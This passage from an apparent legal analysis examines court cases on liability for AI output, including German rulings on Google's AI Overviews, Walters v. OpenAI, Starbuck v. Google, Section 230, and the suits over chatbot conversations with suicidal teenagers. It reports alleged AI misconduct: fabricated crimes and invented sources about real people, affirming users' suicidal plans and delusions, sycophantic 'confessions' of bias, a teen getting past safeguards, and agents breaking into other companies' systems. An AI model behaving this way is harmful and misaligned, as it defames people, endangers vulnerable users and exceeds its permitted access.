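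Some searches also showed paid advertisements for imitations directly above the overview. This did not help the claimant, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Google does not itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers book that trademark as a keyword. The unfair competition claim failed because Google does not sell perfume and receives no payment for the links in the AI text.

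### How far the two rulings conflict

The law firm SKW Schwarz considers the decisions "not necessarily contradictory" (*KI Flash*, 2026). Both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or a statement by Google, but the texts differed. The perfume answers largely reflected what the linked sites contained, while the overviews about the publishers added accusations and gave advice. The legal tests also differed. Someone can make a false statement without using a trademark to promote anything, so even if Google was the author of both texts, it could still win in Berlin.

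The Berlin court also did not decide whether Google had wrongly failed to act after a complaint, because the perfume company had made clear that it was not raising that question. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that the court assigned Google only limited liability as an indirect contributor, but the judgment does not make that finding.

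The courts disagree about how the product works and how people read it. The Munich court found that only Google could influence the algorithms that wrote the answer, while the Berlin court found that Google did not steer the content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* questions the Berlin finding, because Google picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. The experiments with Grok's system prompt support this criticism, since a few lines of instructions changed Grok's answer about political violence. The Berlin finding is stronger if steering the content means choosing which sellers to mention, because the perfume company could not show that Google did so.

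Neither court cited research on what users believe about the summaries. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, mentions a study of 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5 percent when a summary appeared. This fits the Munich court's view that many people stop at the summary, but it doesn't show whether they think Google wrote it.

An overview that accurately summarised a defamatory web page would test the disagreement properly. The Berlin reasoning suggests that the accusation would still be attributed to the website. The Munich court's main reason would not apply, because the claim would have a source, but its point about wording and structure might be enough to make Google directly liable. The court held that Google had made even the complaints from customer reviews its own by reformulating them, which suggests that a faithful paraphrase could create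 liability. That would affect far more summaries than a rule limited to invented claims.

### Google's appeal and later German cases

Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling on 12 June, according to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). The company told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. According to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), which cites Reuters, Google also said that most overviews are correct but some lose context or misread a page. That may well be true, but it is not much of a defence for a particular false statement. A newspaper is liable for one defamatory article even if the rest of the issue is accurate.

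The appeal appears to have been undecided as of early December 2026. The case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice in its present form because German procedure does not allow appeals to that court in interim proceedings. Vetrugno expects the court to take up the question in a different case. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm found similar responsibility for AI output under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno also points to a Hamburg decision of September 2025 that applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up. In the same month a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview in question was not false.

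A newer case from Aachen concerns AI Mode and a doctor rather than a company. The doctor was a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague pointed out Google's answer to a search for the doctor's name and the German word for suspension from duties. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that the answer attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to the doctor, all of which concerned another former professor.

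The doctor wrote to Google the same day and described the mix-up. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's warning on 15 September had no effect either. The Aachen Regional Court then issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false claims, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October. The doctor had an order about six weeks after discovering the error, whereas the publishers had waited almost four months after their first complaint. In both cases the complaint procedure had failed to correct a mistake that Google could have found by comparing its answer with the sources.

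### Whether a company should answer for its AI as for an employee

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling and want to apply its principle much more widely. They argue that a company should be as liable for errors in summaries written by AI as it would be if it had hired people to write them. They would treat AI agents that sign contracts or give medical advice the same way. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace employees with AI even where the AI did worse work, because they would avoid liability as well as save on wages.

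They also rely on an older distinction between carriers, such as telephone companies, and publishers. In their view, internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suited them, and Section 230 has helped them do so in the United States. They classify an AI Overview as publishing because it rewrites its source material. This part of their argument closely matches the Munich court's first reason.

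The comparison with employees is less exact, and works better as a reason for changing the law than as a description of it. An employer is usually liable for an employee's fault, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected the parallel for English law because a chatbot is not a person. The German injunction avoids this problem because it requires no fault, but it only orders Google to stop. German law normally requires fault for damages, so a court would have to ask what Google should have done differently.

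The most serious objection to the proposal is the difficulty of checking so many summaries. Schneier and Sanders themselves cite tests in which about 10 percent of overviews contained mistakes. They calculate that, with more than five trillion searches a year, this means 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than people could review. A publisher with human writers can have an editor read each text first, whereas Google would have to rely on another automated system, which would also make mistakes.

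How much this matters depends on when the duty to check begins. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court replied that Google had offered nothing to support this. The court was willing to consider a duty that starts only with a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Under such a rule, the work of checking would grow with the number of complaints, not searches. For Verlagshaus24, checking would have meant opening the first linked article and noticing that it did not name the publishers.

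Even a duty triggered by complaints could be expensive. The law firm Grünecker, which prefers the Berlin approach, suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this part of the Munich ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, because the court did not limit the duty to obvious violations. Google would have to investigate disputed claims and then keep them from reappearing in different words, since its system writes each answer afresh. Grünecker also warns that wide liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The rule on proof adds to this incentive. If Google must show that every damaging factual claim is true, the cheapest response is to stop producing overviews when someone searches for a company's name and "scam", which would benefit dishonest companies as well as honest ones.

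Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may stop being commercially viable, and see no reason to accommodate systems that cannot be trusted. For search, the loss seems bearable, because someone worried about a subscription trap would lose the summary but still get the links, including any genuine warnings. The Munich court's argument that people can manage without the feature is weaker for a chatbot without a list of results, because if it refuses to discuss complaints about a company, the user has to look elsewhere.

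## Defamation suits against AI companies in the United States

People who sue in the United States over a chatbot's false statements usually want damages, and for those they must show that the company was at fault. The publishers in Munich did not have to prove fault, because they asked only for an order to stop. No American court had awarded damages in such a case by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed a suit against Google to continue.

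### What a claimant must prove

The details differ between states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things.

| What the claimant must prove | Difficulty when a chatbot wrote the statement |
|---|---|
| A false statement of fact that harms the claimant's reputation | The company can argue that no sensible reader takes a chatbot's answer as fact |
| Publication, meaning that the statement reached someone else | Chats are private, so the claimant may not know who read it |
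| Fault | Usually no employee saw the sentence before the user did |
| Injury | A reader who checks the answer may think no worse of the claimant |

Courts also have to decide who the publisher is. Bloomberg Government lists the system's owner, developer and deployer as candidates. OpenAI fills all three roles when someone uses ChatGPT directly. If a bank's chatbot defamed a customer, however, both the bank and the developer might count as publishers.

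The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show actual malice, a standard the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. This requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but it does not require spite. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had that knowledge or recklessness.

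That rule works for newspapers, where a reporter and an editor have normally read a story before it appears. AI companies can argue that it rules out liability for chatbots. *Can AI Defame?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the defence that "hallucinations", a model's invented statements, do not result from human choice and so cannot involve actual malice. If courts always accepted this defence, a public figure could never win, even against a company that had known about a falsehood for years. Bloomberg Government expects judges to treat a company's failure to act after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard.

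### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio programme on gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied with a fabricated claim that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had good reason to doubt this, because he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, and within 90 minutes he knew it was false.

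Walters sued OpenAI anyway. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three independent grounds for the ruling, each enough for OpenAI to win.

One of Cason's grounds was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed ChatGPT's answer without trying to verify it. Under Georgia law, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason also relied on the view of Riehl himself, who testified, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, that he had not believed the answer.

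OpenAI's warnings were important in this case. Some were general, such as a line under the text box saying that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. Others were specific to Riehl's request. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, ChatGPT had told him that it could not access the internet or open the link he had supplied, and that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

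Walters had argued that warnings should not be enough. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true. The comparison fits the general warning, which appeared whatever ChatGPT said and so gave Riehl no particular reason to doubt this answer. It fits the specific warnings less well, because someone who admits to not having read a complaint gives listeners a good reason to doubt their summary of it.

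Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. According to the ABA Journal, an American lawyers' magazine, Walters's lawyer had said that a careful person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason replied that treating publishers as negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes would impose strict liability. Walters needed evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take, and he had none. He also did not dispute an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

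In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman worries about this part of the ruling. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Comparing one developer with the others also reveals little if they are all careless in the same way.

Because Walters was a public figure, he would have needed to show actual malice even if he had proved negligence. He offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucinations rules out actual malice. But the case before Cason did not involve a complaint that OpenAI had ignored, so her reasoning probably would not protect a company that took general precautions and then did nothing about a falsehood it knew of.

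The last ground was damages. Walters conceded he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the suit at that point, and that such a weak case offers only limited guidance for others. A claimant who had lost a job because an employer believed ChatGPT would have had a much stronger case on both meaning and damages.

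### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, had more evidence of complaints. He had already sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and they settled. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, set out the events as Starbuck alleges them, because a judge must assume at this stage that a claimant's factual allegations are true.

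In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and, when asked, generating arguments for his execution. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had just resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

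The suit covers 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after the second letter. They included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had joined the Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google does not argue that any of the statements were true. Bard's statements are not among the 22, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as being about them. They may still be evidence of what Google knew.

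Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments. To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a claimant has to show only that success is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Starbuck will win.

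On the issue of publication, Google complained that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Starbuck alleged that two strangers had asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI, and that his children and colleagues had also received false statements. Adams accepted that Starbuck did not yet have to name the strangers. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that this would probably become a problem later, because both sides would want to question them under oath.

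Google relied on the Georgia ruling, but Adams found it of little help. Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, including about what Riehl saw and believed. Delaware law also requires only that a reader would understand the statement's defamatory meaning, not proof that a reader believed it. Google's warnings did not help its case either. Neither side had put them before the court, so Adams could not tell how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

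The letters to Google's legal department were Starbuck's most conventional evidence of actual malice, since courts have accepted a refusal to retract a known falsehood as such evidence. Google objected that he had not described what the letters said, but Google had not produced them either. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same 22 claims, reached the people responsible for the AI's output and gone unanswered.

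That is possible only if the AI had made the same claims before August, since the letters came before all 22 statements. The shooting story, for example, is dated two months after the second letter. A letter complaining about false accusations of sexual assault would not show that anyone at Google knew about an invented shooting, but it might show that Google knew its tools kept inventing crimes about Starbuck. He would then have to persuade a court that this general knowledge made Google reckless about the next false claim.

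On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of actual harm. Adams found Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress sufficient even under that law. Starbuck says he fears an attack on himself or his family, and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him.

### The chatbot's statements about Google

Starbuck also cites the AI's output as evidence against Google. According to the complaint, the output described a "deliberate, engineered bias" in the AI, meant to damage the reputation of people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. If Google's staff had deliberately built in such a bias, that would be a clear case of actual malice.

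Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the confession, but Adams refused to assume so at this stage. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own programming, find that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, an analysis for AEI, Calvert (2026) repeats her word and identifies the confession as a new way to prove actual malice in a libel case.

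In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, written when Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh (2025) dismisses the AI's supposed admissions as "red herrings". He does not regard a chatbot's statements about facts or law as admissions by its owner, or even as evidence that the statements are true. He thinks actual malice depends on what the company knew, not what the AI "knows", and could be shown if, as alleged, Google's executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods and let them continue.

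The way language models work supports Volokh's position. A model generates statements about its own design by the same process that produced the story about the shooting. It has no general ability to inspect its training or read its developer's internal emails. Models also tend to agree with the person asking, so a user who suspects political bias can often get a model to say it is biased. A model's statement about its system prompt might be better evidence, because the prompt is part of its input, but the prompt itself would be much better.

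Google also pointed out that Starbuck claims its AI routinely produces falsehoods, yet asks the court to accept as true the AI's output admitting wrongdoing. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since an unreliable source can sometimes be right. But Starbuck would need other evidence that this output was accurate, and that evidence could prove the point without the chatbot.

The AI's statements about itself mattered more for showing publication than for showing malice. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams described this figure as the necessary link between the 22 statements and the people who might have read them. Unless the chatbot had access to Google's usage records, it almost certainly made the number up. On malice, Adams could also point to the letters, the posts on X and the invented sources.

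The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google, such as records of complaints and changes to the system, that could show whether anyone deliberately targeted him or ignored his letters. That may justify letting a case with several documented complaints continue. Letting a case continue when the only evidence is a chatbot's confession would be a poor rule, because almost anyone could obtain one and then impose considerable expense on the company. Many companies could face such suits in Delaware, where about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered.

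### Section 230 and generated text

Google did not ask Adams to apply Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. For its motion, the company assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory. Section 230 could still matter a great deal. If it covered chatbots, Starbuck's letters would not help him, because American courts have applied the immunity even where a service ignored a complaint.

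Under the statute, courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI company helps create the text its model generates.

In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The statute's wording supports them, because it covers only information from another provider. No one but Google's AI wrote the sentence about Starbuck shooting a man, and if the AI also invented its sources, Google had no other provider to name. Under Schneier and Sanders's argument that rewriting a source counts as publishing, accurate summaries would also fall outside the immunity.

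Some precedent favours AI companies. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text from two court cases and so seemed to connect a man with indecency involving a child. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune, although its software had shortened and arranged the text and Google had left the result up after he complained. A company could argue that a chatbot summarising web pages also shortens and arranges existing text, but more extensively.

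This argument is reasonable for a summary that stays close to its sources, because the injured person can still sue whoever first made the accusation. It is much weaker when the model adds the accusation, since every disputed word in *O'Kroley* came from an existing document, though their arrangement was misleading. A company might instead argue that the user is the other provider. Asking a question does not make someone the author of a false answer, although a user who instructs a chatbot to write a defamatory story contributes more to it.

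Deployers might have a better claim to immunity than developers. A bank that deployed a model could argue that the developer was the "other" provider and that the bank only displayed the text. A court would have to decide whether the bank's own instructions and documents had contributed to the falsehood. If they had not, the bank might be immune, leaving the plaintiff with only the developer to sue.

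Courts do not appear to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated text. Cason ruled for OpenAI on other grounds, and Adams expressly took no position on wider questions about AI and defamation. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government said only that the immunity "may not apply" when a court regards the AI as the company's own product.

### Warnings in Georgia and Munich

The Georgia court accepted warnings as part of OpenAI's defence, while the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers. The facts explain much of the difference. The Georgia court considered one reader who knew that ChatGPT invented things and had received specific warnings about his request. The Munich court considered search users in general, who saw two overviews that gave no sign they might be unreliable.

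The law also differed. OpenAI's warnings helped the company because they affected how a reader would understand the answer and showed that it had taken care. Evidence of care would not have helped Google in Munich, where liability did not depend on fault.

Both courts might agree about a warning that is specific and visible. A chatbot that says it has found no source for an accusation gives readers a reason to disbelieve the accusation, although it would be better not to make it at all. The courts disagree about general warnings. Goldman observes that if these are enough, chatbot defamation suits have no future, because every company can print one. The Munich court avoids that result by considering what people are likely to understand from the text when they read it alone.

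A general warning also does little for the person the answer describes. It may persuade some readers to check, but those who don't will go on believing the claim. Walters pointed out that the law already recognises this problem with rumours, since people who repeat one do not escape liability merely by admitting they are unsure of it.

### Whether a complaint should start a duty to correct

Under American law, complaining that an AI system's answer is false can already affect a defamation case. Walters could not recover punitive damages because he never asked for a retraction, while Starbuck's complaints helped his case continue. Neither rule directly requires a company to correct anything. For a public figure, a complaint mainly helps to prove actual malice if the company keeps publishing the falsehood.

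Anyone imposing a direct duty would have to define what counts as a correction. Google told Adams that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but she found no binding authority requiring him to. A filter can block one claim within minutes, but a filter for accusations of sexual assault would not have stopped the story about the shooting. Google could block all answers about Starbuck, but that would also remove true information.

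A more workable duty would begin with a complaint that identifies the false claim and explains the error. The company would then have to check its sources, remove the claim if nothing supported it, and apply a stricter test to later accusations of crime against the same person. The test could simply require a source that names the person and reports the accusation. Google could have done that check as soon as the doctor in the Aachen case complained.

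A duty of this kind would miss harm like that done to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. In December 2025, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview and cancelled one of his concerts. He said the overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

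MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that he argued the company was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the overview, meaning its predictable repetition by others. Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* reports that he filed a notice ending the suit on 29 July, and Global News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) confirmed in August that it was over. The case therefore produced no ruling on Google's responsibility.

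On the facts he alleged, MacIsaac would have avoided two of the problems that led to Walters's defeat. He could identify a reader who took the overview seriously enough to cancel a concert, and point to a loss. He would probably still have failed to prove fault in an American court. As a well-known musician, he would likely count as a public figure, and he learned of the overview only when the First Nation confronted him, so he could not have warned Google before then. Canadian law does not impose the actual malice rule, so his prospects were better in Ontario.

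A duty that began when he complained would have protected his later concerts but not the one he lost. To recover that loss under a negligence standard, someone in his position would have to show that Google should have prevented the first false answer. Cason's ruling does not rule out such a claim, because she rejected Walters's case for lack of evidence about reasonable precautions. A private claimant could try to supply that evidence by showing, for instance, that an affordable check would have found that no source attributed the criminal conviction to the person named.

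## Lawsuits over chatbot conversations that harmed users

In one group of American cases, the injured person is the chatbot's user rather than someone the chatbot allegedly defamed, and the claimant is often a relative of a user who died. A reply that agrees with a paranoid belief, or that keeps a suicidal teenager talking, may contain no statement that a court could call untrue. The claimants therefore argue that the company sold a defective product.

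De Vynck reports in *Who takes responsibility for AI?* that none of these cases had gone to trial by July 2026. The accounts of how chatbots harmed users are therefore allegations that no jury has tested.

### From a false statement to a defective product

Most of the suits combine claims of design defect, failure to warn and negligence. A design defect is a danger in a product's design, so every copy has it. Some courts ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, and often want proof that a safer design was feasible. A company is liable for failure to warn if it did not adequately tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. For negligence, the claimant must show that the company took too little care in designing, testing or marketing the product.

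Claims over a chatbot's design or warnings can rest on strict liability, under which Mark Walters would not have needed evidence of what a careful publisher does. But a claimant in a design case usually needs technical evidence of how the company could have built a safer chatbot.

Under product law, claimants also don't have to identify a particular sentence and an employee who was at fault for it. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026) reports that claimants hope to avoid Section 230 in a similar way, by targeting human-like design, persistent memory and features that prolong use, which no other "information content provider" supplied. The main obstacle is that product law developed around physical goods. American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, and a company can argue that they should treat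 a chatbot's replies the same way.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, used it to talk to a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones* and later died by suicide. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the chatbot had damaged her son's mental health and caused his death, and that Google had helped develop the technology. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

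Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit under the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* describes the company's two main arguments. The company argued that American courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a young person to suicide. It also argued that users have a right to receive speech, which a court would infringe by ordering fundamental changes to the chatbots. The company compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Google said it had played no part in the death.

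On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the main claims. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", because the companies had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive the output. She also let the claims against Google continue, the Associated Press reported.

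Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the discussion of users' rights odd, since the companies are not the listeners and it is unclear whether they claim to be the publishers. Companies have a reason to leave this unclear, because a company that claims its own right to free speech has to say that it is the speaker, which would undermine any claim to immunity under Section 230. If it relies on its users' rights instead, it can avoid choosing between a free speech defense and Section 230 immunity.

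Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it unfortunate that the answer might be no. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the company's attempt to appeal before trial and argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE also faults Conway for examining the issue only superficially. The criticism has some force, because if a chatbot's replies had no protection at all, a state could punish a company for political answers it disliked. Conway did not go that far, and a court could protect the replies while still letting a parent sue over the app's memory or its lack of age checks.

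Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. But this was a preliminary ruling based on Garcia's allegations. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no court found that Character.AI was defective or that it caused the death. Kerschner and colleagues still consider it an open question whether a chatbot is a product.

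### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over several weeks, including about suicide, and took his own life in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August that year. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also claims unfair competition, wrongful death and the losses that Adam could have sued over had he lived.

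The parents allege that design decisions led ChatGPT to validate and encourage their son's plans, according to their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). A petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes what their case and seven similar ones have in common. The claimants say OpenAI fostered psychological dependence by designing ChatGPT to remember intimate details, convey human-like empathy, prolong conversations, and tend strongly to affirm users' emotions. They also say its constant availability could let it replace human relationships.

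OpenAI says that Adam circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards, and De Vynck reports that the chatbot urged him 74 times over five months to call a crisis line. A user's misuse can defeat a product claim, but generally only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to show that here, because it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager might reword a request until the chatbot answers.

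The 74 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had prepared for such conversations and that its safeguards operated, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger many times and let the conversations continue. The Raines allege that OpenAI already blocks users who seek copyrighted material and chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, a different design was technically feasible, though it might not have been safer, because ending the conversation could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

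In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them, which tied the Raines to the timetable of claimants who had sued months later. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the common allegations as being that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied harmful information.

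At a hearing on 24 July the judge began to plan the litigation, which could last years. Lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Four more suits followed on 14 October, and the claimants' lawyers expect those to join the group.

### The suits by state attorneys general

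State attorneys general can sue companies on the public's behalf. Kentucky's was the first to sue over an AI chatbot, in a 2026 case against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October.

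| State | Allegations that distinguish its suit |
|---|---|
| Florida | Negligence, defective design and public nuisance, as well as deception |
| Arizona | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends |
| Idaho | OpenAI's recklessness has cost lives and now threatens "civilizational collapse" |
| Iowa | A separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents |
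| Montana | Breaches of state privacy law |
| Arkansas, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia | Mainly the allegations common to the eight October suits |
| Texas | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, nine of them also against Altman, who allegedly pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. On design, Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without the harmful features and followed its own scientists' advice on testing. This part of the case needs more detail, because "without the harmful features" hardly describes an alternative design, and testing can reveal a defect without showing how to remove it. Florida also counts the possible extinction of humanity among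 ChatGPT's risks, which has little to do with whether the current chatbot is safe for a teenager.

The eight states mainly allege deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The states say OpenAI knew of the dangers, partly from whistleblowers, and kept releasing models without enough testing. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that broke into other companies' systems. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits should not count as eight independent investigations.

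Possible political motives are also a reason to wait for the evidence, though they do not make the allegations false. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. The Texas complaints described in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* are much the same as those of the other states.

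OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company. In response to Florida, it said that it estimates users' ages, gives a more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain, and offers parents monitoring tools, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

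In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of its chatbot for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the eight states' allegations may all concern incidents before that release. The states reply that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses media for children, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

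The states' deception claims face fewer obstacles than the families' claims. The states are suing over advertisements and safety promises that they allege were false. People at OpenAI wrote and approved these statements, so there is no dispute about who is speaking, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Florida defines a deceptive act as one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that harms them, so a penalty need not depend on proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Each wilful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

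### Whether a chatbot is like a spreadsheet

David Sacks, an investor who had recently been one of the White House's top AI advisers, argued against developer liability in a podcast interview in May 2026. In his view, a developer cannot know exactly how people use its product. He argued that nobody holds Microsoft liable when a money launderer uses an Excel spreadsheet, so an AI company should not be to blame when a criminal uses its model.

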